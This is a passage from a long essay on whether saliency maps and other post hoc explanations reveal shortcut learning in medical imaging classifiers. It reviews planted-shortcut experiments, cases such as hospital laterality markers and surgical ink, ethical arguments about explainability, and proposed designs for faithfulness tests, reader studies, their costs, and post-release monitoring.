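Weak evidence doesn't prove that every model was useless, and Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that some papers they excluded might pass after revision. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* later named shortcuts as a major reason for the lack of usable models.

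Roberts and colleagues could not judge whether the inputs were biased in 38 of the papers, because deep-learning models learn their own abstract features. They still advised authors to demonstrate interpretability with methods such as saliency maps, which they called "a necessary consideration for adoption into clinical practice". This advice doesn't mention testing the maps. A referee who followed it might ask for a heat map from a model that distinguishes children from adults and get one with a red patch over the lungs, because children's lungs are smaller.

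### Planting a shortcut to see who finds it

We can't know what the developers in the COVID-19 papers would have noticed if they had examined their maps more carefully. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of problem in the laboratory by planting shortcuts in models.

The researchers trained models to estimate the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. To give a model a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one category, such as children who hadn't reached puberty. They checked that the model had learned the shortcut by adding it to images the model had placed in other categories. If more than 85 percent moved to the shortcut's category,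 they classed the model as faulty. For a normal model, fewer than 10 percent could move, whichever shortcut was added.

The researchers compared each saliency map with an ideal map that marked only the shortcut. The table shows the average similarity for hand X-rays, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Method | Tag present, model relies on it | Tag present, model ignores it | Blur present, model relies on it |
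|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps marked the tag when the model relied on it, but also, to a considerable degree, when the model did not. A developer who saw a red patch over the tag might therefore discard a sound model. The maps were poor at revealing the blur even when the researchers knew it was there.

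In a harder test, the researchers used only ordinary images without the shortcut, as a developer who didn't know what to look for might, and compared maps from faulty and normal models. When the shortcut was a tag on hand X-rays, guided backpropagation produced similar maps from both models (a similarity score of 0.75), so the maps would not have alerted the developer. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which the researchers classed as weak similarity. Those maps did change, but a developer with only one model would have no normal version for comparison. Arun and colleagues found that even two training runs on the same data can produce different maps.

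Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) had the same weakness. When the tester supplied examples, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When the tester asked only about the parts of the hand that radiologists use to judge bone age, the results for faulty and normal models were statistically indistinguishable.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, but only 51 described themselves as researchers or practitioners in the field. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Some participants saw only predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results or the training images that had most influenced a prediction.

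Without a warning about possible shortcuts, participants who saw only predictions gave both the normal and the faulty model a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations gave the normal model 4 and the faulty one 3. The explanations seem to have made people more hesitant about the faulty model, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hesitant evaluator might still approve it. With the warning, only the TCAV group clearly rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. The SmoothGrad group's median stayed at 3.

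The paper's conclusion that the explanations were "ineffective" is therefore slightly too strong for the unwarned participants, whose ratings moved in the right direction. The experiment also did not involve a medical model, so it is only indirect evidence of how a radiologist or hospital evaluator would perform. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and offers a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task.

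### Faults that people did find

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed that X-ray models could exploit which hospital an X-ray came from. They trained networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Indiana, and Mount Sinai in New York. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals. Networks could also identify an X-ray's hospital system and department with extremely high accuracy.

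If pneumonia is much more common in one hospital's X-rays than in another's, recognizing the hospital helps a model predict pneumonia without using the lungs' appearance. In his thesis, DeGrave says that saliency maps, together with separate subgroup analyses, showed that a pneumonia model identified hospitals from their laterality markers. The maps suggested where to look, and tests on other hospitals' X-rays showed that the problem affected accuracy.

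Winkler and colleagues found a shortcut in a skin cancer classifier that was already approved for sale in Europe. Doctors sometimes mark skin with an ink called gentian violet before surgery. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) examined how this ink affected the classifier's melanoma diagnoses. According to DeGrave, the researchers compared the classifier's output before and after the ink was applied to the skin and found that the classifier relied partly on the ink.

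This comparison would have exposed the problem without a heat map, because the mole stays the same and a change in the score after marking can't reflect a change in the disease. The Winkler study is therefore strong evidence for testing a suspected shortcut directly, but weaker evidence that finding one requires an explanation.

### Auditing a model with generated images

To audit a melanoma classifier with counterfactual images, developers train a second model to generate altered versions of a photograph that raise or lower the melanoma score. Physicians can then compare the versions and describe what changed. If the higher-scoring versions consistently have darker pigment or more hair, the classifier may be using that feature, and using hair would be a shortcut.

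An altered image can show the mole as darker or with a more ragged border, while a heat map would highlight the same area for both features. It can also show a change in lighting across the whole photograph, which would be difficult to show by highlighting a region.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this approach on dermatology classifiers. The abstract in Stanford DBDS's *Roxana Daneshjou lands cover of Nature Biomedical Engineering* describes the task as telling melanomas from harmless lesions that resemble them. DeGrave's thesis reports that the classifiers used detailed medical features that dermatologists also use. But they often used irrelevant features too, including artifacts of how the photograph was taken.

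Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, gives the example of a classifier that wrongly associated hairy skin with the likelihood of melanoma. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, said that finding such a problem would give developers the chance to correct it. Hair can be medically irrelevant and look ordinary in a clinical photograph, so a developer might not think to test for it unprompted.

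Counterfactual images also need testing, because a generator can change several things at once. DeGrave's earlier team had used a generator on the COVID-19 X-rays to make uninfected patients look infected and vice versa. It changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but it also added or removed laterality markers and altered the edges of the image. The classifiers reliably changed their predictions for these images. This showed that the changes mattered in combination, but not how much each one contributed, so the team still needed to swap the markers separately.

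The generator for the COVID-19 X-rays also learned from the data without using the classifier, so it could have found differences between infected and uninfected patients that the classifier did not rely on. Other methods train the generator to change a particular classifier's output, which ties the images more closely to the audited model. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes one such method, which keeps the classifier fixed while the generator learns. Google used it on models for eye photographs and chest X-rays, including some that predict a patient's race from an X-ray.

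Physicians must name what changed, which adds another source of error. They may describe a change as "more irregular pigment" when the classifier responded to contrast. As with TCAV, the name is a hypothesis until someone shows that changing that feature alone changes the score.

### What the successful investigations had in common

Zech and colleagues doubted that a model trained at one hospital would work at another, DeGrave's COVID-19 team suspected the way developers had combined their data, and Winkler and colleagues suspected the surgical ink marks on the skin. Their experience fits the laboratory finding that explanations work better for people who already know what to look for. The dermatology audit is an exception because its generated images could suggest features nobody had listed beforehand, although physicians still had to recognize which ones were medically irrelevant.

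The investigators also looked for patterns across many images. A developer could dismiss a single saliency map that highlights a laterality marker as coincidence, but would find it much harder to dismiss maps that highlight markers repeatedly across a dataset. Referees cannot see such a pattern in papers that print only one to three maps.

Most importantly, the investigators checked the explanations by changing the image and rerunning the model, or by testing the model on data from elsewhere. Changing the image is usually the more specific test, because accuracy can fall at a new hospital for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. However, outside data can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for by editing an image. The COVID-19 developers would have done better to use both tests than to print more maps, especially since some of the shortcuts in their data weren't confined to one part of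 the X-ray.

### Has a misleading explanation harmed a patient?

None of these studies traces an injury to a misleading explanation. They examined models, images and published papers but didn't follow patients through treatment, so they can't rule out that such harm has occurred. DeGrave warns that unexpected behavior by medical AI could cause misdiagnoses and other harm, but doesn't report an actual case.

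An incident report would need unusual detail to show that an explanation misled a clinician: the model's prediction, the explanation on the screen and what the clinician did in response. If a radiologist missed a pneumothorax after the software classified the X-ray as normal, the report might show that the software was wrong. Showing that the heat map contributed would also require evidence that the radiologist would have acted differently without it.

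Patient harm is even harder to trace to an explanation when the explanation misled a developer or hospital evaluator. A hospital might buy a faulty model partly because its heat maps looked convincing, and a patient might receive a wrong diagnosis two years later. The patient's record would contain the diagnosis, but probably not the heat maps that influenced the purchase.

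## What should be done about explanations that have not been tested?

Researchers and ethicists have proposed four responses to untested explanations. Some would test only the predictions and stop asking for explanations. Others argue that clinicians and patients have a right to reasons for the predictions. A third group would replace opaque models with ones people can understand, and a fourth would keep explanations but test them like any other output of a medical device.

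### Test the predictions instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods offer false hope in healthcare. They proposed instead "thorough and rigorous validation" of AI systems in many different populations (quoted in Holm, 2023, *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*). They accept that explanations can help developers, but they don't think a doctor should use one to justify an individual prediction.

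Critics also point to what Holm calls the interpretability gap. A heat map can mark part of a lung, but it doesn't show which feature there influenced the model's output. A radiologist who sees an opacity under the red patch will probably assume that it was the opacity. Even a perfectly faithful map leaves out this information, and people tend to assume whatever fits their existing beliefs.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues warn that post hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how a model works. They add that an explanation could confuse people investigating a mistake, because it only approximates the calculation that went wrong. They want regulators to rely more on clinical trials with the intended users, at least for riskier devices. They also suggest letting users rerun a model with altered inputs.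 A radiologist could then cover a chest drain in the image and see whether the pneumothorax score falls.

This position draws on a comparison with how medicine treats drugs, for which Holm cites the ethicist Alex John London. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Conversely, surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because of a persuasive theory of how cancer returns, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong.

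The best reply is that a doctor can infer little about an individual patient from an average. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* that even a carefully validated system makes random errors, as well as systematic errors on patients who differ from its training data. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because a model's input changes with the scanner, while a pill's chemistry is the same in every hospital. Chang and colleagues report that the AUC of lung cancer models commonly falls by about 0.05 to 0.10 at other centers.

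But this reply supports only explanations that help doctors recognize errors, and most experiments have not shown that explanations do this. Testing predictions in more detail, such as by reporting separate results for patients without chest drains, would solve part of the problem. If nobody has tested a product's explanation, displaying the prediction alone is the safer default.

### Give clinicians and patients reasons

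Amann and colleagues argue that omitting explanations threatens core values of medical ethics, including patients' autonomy. They distinguish a general account of how a system works from an explanation of one prediction. Laboratory tests usually come with only the general account, so a doctor may know the chemistry but be unable to explain a particular result. For AI, they think informed consent requires at least a description of the system's inputs, outputs and training, and that riskier uses would often need explanations of individual predictions too.

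Holm makes a narrower argument, using an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch. In it, an AI system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. She will want to know why this is better than less drastic surgery, and her doctor can't answer by saying that the system is usually right. Holm believes explanations are necessary when doctors and patients make such decisions together, but accepts that validated accuracy may be enough for some other decisions.

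Later defenses put more weight on responsibility. *Explainability matters*, a 2025 conference paper, argues that explanations help divide legal liability between the clinician or hospital and the manufacturer. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* says doctors should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output. Reasons also make a decision easier to contest, because a patient who doubts a diagnosis can dispute a claim about the shape of a tumor but can hardly dispute a figure such as 82 percent.

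Yet a false reason satisfies none of these duties. If a doctor says that the model recommended surgery because of the tumor's shape, when it responded to the type of scanner, the patient's consent is based on false information. A court that relied on an unfaithful explanation could blame the wrong party. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* itself finds existing methods "somewhat unsatisfactory", and *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) argues that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests. A right to reasons therefore supports testing explanations before anyone relies on them.

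The argument from consent is also weaker for much of imaging than for choosing a treatment. Whether a lung has collapsed doesn't depend on what the patient values. She may reasonably want to know how often the software is wrong and whether a radiologist checked the X-ray, and the hospital can tell her both without a heat map.

### Use models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes her central argument that an explanation matching everything the original model computes would equal that model and make the original unnecessary. She concludes that any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere.

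Some people who otherwise disagree with Rudin also support this position. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* calls post hoc methods crucial for auditing the opaque models already in use, but sees a strong argument for an interpretable model when it performs about as well. Babic and colleagues would require an interpretable model for decisions such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because fairness depends on knowing the rules in advance.

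Rudin shows that a separate explanation must be incomplete, but being incomplete doesn't make it misleading. A map that marks the chest drain leaves out nearly everything about a network's eight million weights, but it shows a radiologist what she most needs to know. Holm compares explanations to the ideal gas law, which simplifies how gases behave but still helps people understand them. A developer can test whether a simplified explanation is accurate enough for its purpose.

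Interpretable models may be less accurate than opaque ones. Amann and colleagues report Rudin's view that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from poor modeling, but they think some applications may need opaque models. In imaging studies, concept bottleneck models matched an ordinary network on knee X-rays but not on bird photographs, and additive models for tissue slides did worse when the answer depended on combinations of patches.

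Interpretable models need testing too, because a concept score can carry hidden information about the diagnosis. A reasonable rule would require developers to try an interpretable model and publish the difference in performance between it and the black-box model. If the black-box model had an AUC of 0.93 and the interpretable one 0.92, a hospital would have good reason to choose the interpretable model. If the interpretable model's AUC were 0.80, choosing it could harm patients far more than it helped them.

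### Keep explanations, but test them

Hatherley and colleagues argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. Human experts often can't report accurately how they reached a judgment, yet we rely on their explanations. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with saliency maps and the AI's predictions than with the predictions alone, and more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. This result is more encouraging than most of the evidence on wrong AI advice, but it doesn't show that other products' maps work.

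The comparison with human experts has limits. A radiologist can ask a colleague a follow-up question, and after years of working together she knows when to doubt him. She can't question a static heat map, and she may not have used the software long enough to learn when it is unreliable.

Two frameworks published in 2026 are attempts to put this position into practice. Savage, Sulam and colleagues propose in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* that an explanation should be technically robust, suit its users and fit the clinical task. They distinguish features that are sufficient for a prediction from those that are necessary. A lung opacity is sufficient if the model still predicts pneumonia when given only the opacity, and necessary if removing it changes the prediction. Two maps could differ simply because one marks sufficient features and the other marks necessary ones.

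The framework's requirement that explanations fit the task would rule out some heat maps before any testing. A surgeon planning a biopsy needs a location, but a doctor estimating a child's bone age from a hand X-ray has no single abnormality to find, so similar cases or a counterfactual image would be more informative than a heat map. Under the framework, developers would build ways to collect feedback, vendors would organize the data, and hospitals would check and monitor the explanations locally.

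*Evaluating Explainability* is by FDA scientists but doesn't represent the agency's policy. It tests whether an explanation is consistent, agrees with experts, is faithful to the model and is useful to clinicians, in that order. Only explanations that pass the earlier tests go on to a study with clinicians, which saves money.

However, a developer following this order might discard a correct map before learning that the classifier was faulty. A correct map of the pneumothorax classifier, for example, would mark the chest drain and so disagree with the experts. The FDA scientists recognize that a faithful map can mark irrelevant background, and they recommend judging faithfulness and agreement with experts independently. That advice is hard to reconcile with their sequence. They also set no pass marks, leaving developers to choose and justify their own.

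### What a sufficient test would contain

A test should begin with a written claim about what the explanation does. *Data over dialogue* (2025) observes that the aims of post hoc explanations are often under-specified. "Shows where the AI looked" is too vague to test. "Marks the area whose removal lowers the pneumothorax score most" and "helps emergency doctors reject false alarms" are both specific enough, but they need different studies. The company should set the claim and the pass mark before it sees any results.

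If the company claims that the map shows what drove the score, it needs a faithfulness test with random controls. For a map that marks a tenth of each X-ray, the tester removes that tenth and reruns the classifier, then does the same with randomly chosen areas of equal size and similar brightness. In an invented example, removing the marked areas might lower the average score from 0.82 to 0.40, while removing random areas lowers it only to 0.75. The map would then contain information about the model. If removing random areas lowered the score to 0.42, most of the fall to 0.40 would come from damaging the image.

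The tester should repeat this with several ways of filling the gap, since the choice of fill changed the results so much in the breast MRI study. The test should also include the model's wrong predictions. It helps to try the explanation method on a model whose reasoning is known, which *Evaluating Explainability* calls a white box check. For this check, a network with a planted shortcut would be closer to the real product than a simple decision tree.

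A stability test checks whether heat maps stay consistent under changes that shouldn't matter. The FDA scientists ran one on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion. Changing the radiation dose or rotating the image noticeably altered the heat maps, while the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Chang and colleagues also propose comparing maps across scanners and training runs. But a map that never changed would pass all these tests, so the tester should also make a change that does matter, such as digitally removing a tumor, and check that the map changes when the prediction does.

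A claim that an explanation improves decisions needs a reader study. The study should randomly assign readings to four arms: no AI, AI without an explanation, AI with its explanation, and AI with a sham explanation. The sham could be a map from another patient with the same predicted diagnosis, so that it looks believable.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| AI alone and no AI | The effect of the prediction |
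| AI with explanation and AI alone | The total effect of adding the explanation |
| AI with explanation and AI with sham | The effect of the explanation's content |
| AI with sham and AI alone | The effect of displaying something that looks like an explanation |

Two studies give reason to expect the sham to matter. Hatherley and colleagues describe a study in which explanations with no real information produced about as much trust as genuine ones. Savage and colleagues describe an experiment with a sham aneurysm detector that found almost no aneurysms. Radiologists who saw its saliency maps did no worse than those who saw maps from a good model. Perhaps the radiologists ignored the maps, in which case neither the harm from bad maps nor the benefit from good ones would be large.

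The study must include cases where the AI is wrong, preferably the product's own mistakes, shown with the maps it produced for them. The main result should be diagnostic accuracy, reported separately for right and wrong advice. Other outcomes are easier to improve. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten specialists used a simulated AI system to judge how far lung cancer had spread. All three kinds of explanation made them more willing to adopt the system, but this doesn't show that patients would get more accurate diagnoses.

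### Why the same explanation can help one hospital and harm another

Clinicians' accuracy has to be reported separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, because hospitals differ in how often the AI is wrong. In a hypothetical example, adding an explanation to the prediction raises clinicians' accuracy by 2 percentage points when the AI is right and lowers it by 10 points when the AI is wrong.

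| Share of wrong advice | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | +0.8 points |
| 20% | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 | −0.4 points |

In 10,000 cases, the explanation would add 80 correct diagnoses at the hospital where 10 percent of predictions are wrong and remove 40 at the hospital where 20 percent are wrong. The gain and loss would cancel out if one prediction in six were wrong.

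This can happen even if the model performs no worse on any kind of patient. Suppose it is wrong about 30 percent of people with a disease and 8 percent of people without it. Its advice will be wrong for 9.1 percent of patients at a screening clinic where 5 percent have the disease, and for 19 percent at a specialist hospital where half do. If the explanation's effects are the same for sick and healthy patients, it will add about 0.9 points at the clinic and subtract 0.3 at the hospital.

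The mix of cases can distort a reader study in the same way. With these invented effects, a study in which all the advice was correct would show a gain of 2 points, and one in which half the advice was wrong would show a loss of 4. A hospital would need to recalculate either figure with its local error rate before applying it.

Uncertainty in the study's estimates makes the decision harder. Even if the 2-point gain were known exactly, the interval for the 10-point loss might run from 2 to 18 points. The net effect could then range from 0 to +1.6 points at the hospital where 10 percent of the advice is wrong, and from −2.0 to +1.2 points at the hospital where 20 percent is wrong. Accuracy also counts every error equally, although a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary second scan.

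### What it would cost and who would pay

Faithfulness and stability tests mostly use computing time and existing images. The manufacturer can run them most easily because it has access to the model. Reader studies cost more because they need clinicians' time, and none of the frameworks includes a price.

In a rough calculation, most of the cost comes from readings where the AI is right. Suppose the explanation raises clinicians' accuracy from 88 to 90 percent when the AI is right and lowers it from 30 to 20 percent when the AI is wrong. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting each effect, researchers would need about 3,800 readings with right advice and 290 with wrong advice in each arm, or about 16,500 readings across four arms. At three minutes per reading and $200 an hour, both invented figures, clinicians' time would cost about $165,000. The calculation treats the readings as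 independent, which they wouldn't be in practice.

Nearly all of that money would go toward proving a small benefit. A study to detect the large harm would cost only about $23,000. It would compare two arms, AI alone and AI with the explanation, with wrong advice in a quarter of the cases, and would need about 2,300 readings. A regulator or hospital that considered the full study too demanding could still ask for this smaller one.

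The manufacturer should normally pay for testing an explanation, since it makes the claim and profits from it. It already pays for reader studies of some products and could add arms to them to test the explanation. A company that finds this too expensive can leave out the explanation or claim only what it has tested. Because the company has an interest in the result, independent researchers should hold the test images and analyze the data. Public funders could pay for shared image collections with known shortcuts, which would lower the cost for small companies. Hospitals could ask for the results before they buy.

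### Can monitoring do part of the work?

Monitoring after release can measure how often the AI is wrong at each hospital, which no study before release can establish. A hospital could combine its own error rate with the reader study's results, then repeat the calculation after installing a new scanner or updating the software. Staff could also review maps in bulk to find any that repeatedly highlight tubes or lettering. Even critics of explanations support this use. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases.

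Ordinary monitoring can't show whether the explanation helps, because nobody knows what the doctors would have decided without it. A hospital could find out by randomly switching the explanation on and off, for instance by week, while always showing the prediction. This would be easiest to defend ethically if the product had already passed the easier test for harm. Sham explanations should be used only in studies of past cases, because a deliberately false map could harm a current patient.

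If a hospital reads 50,000 chest X-rays a year with AI and 10 percent of the predictions are wrong, each half of the trial would contain 2,500 wrong predictions after a year. If experts established the correct diagnosis for a random tenth of all cases, they would identify about 250 of these errors in each half, close to the 290 needed to detect the 10-point loss. The sample must be random because doctors mostly order follow-up tests for patients they are already worried about, so relying on those tests would miss the errors doctors never suspected.

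Hospitals don't need to wait for such a trial to decide how to handle products already in use. If a company has shown that its map usually marks the tumor, hospitals can keep the map as a guide to location and tell staff that nobody has tested whether it explains the score. If the company hasn't tested its map at all, hospitals can turn it off for clinicians and leave it available to the people who audit the model.
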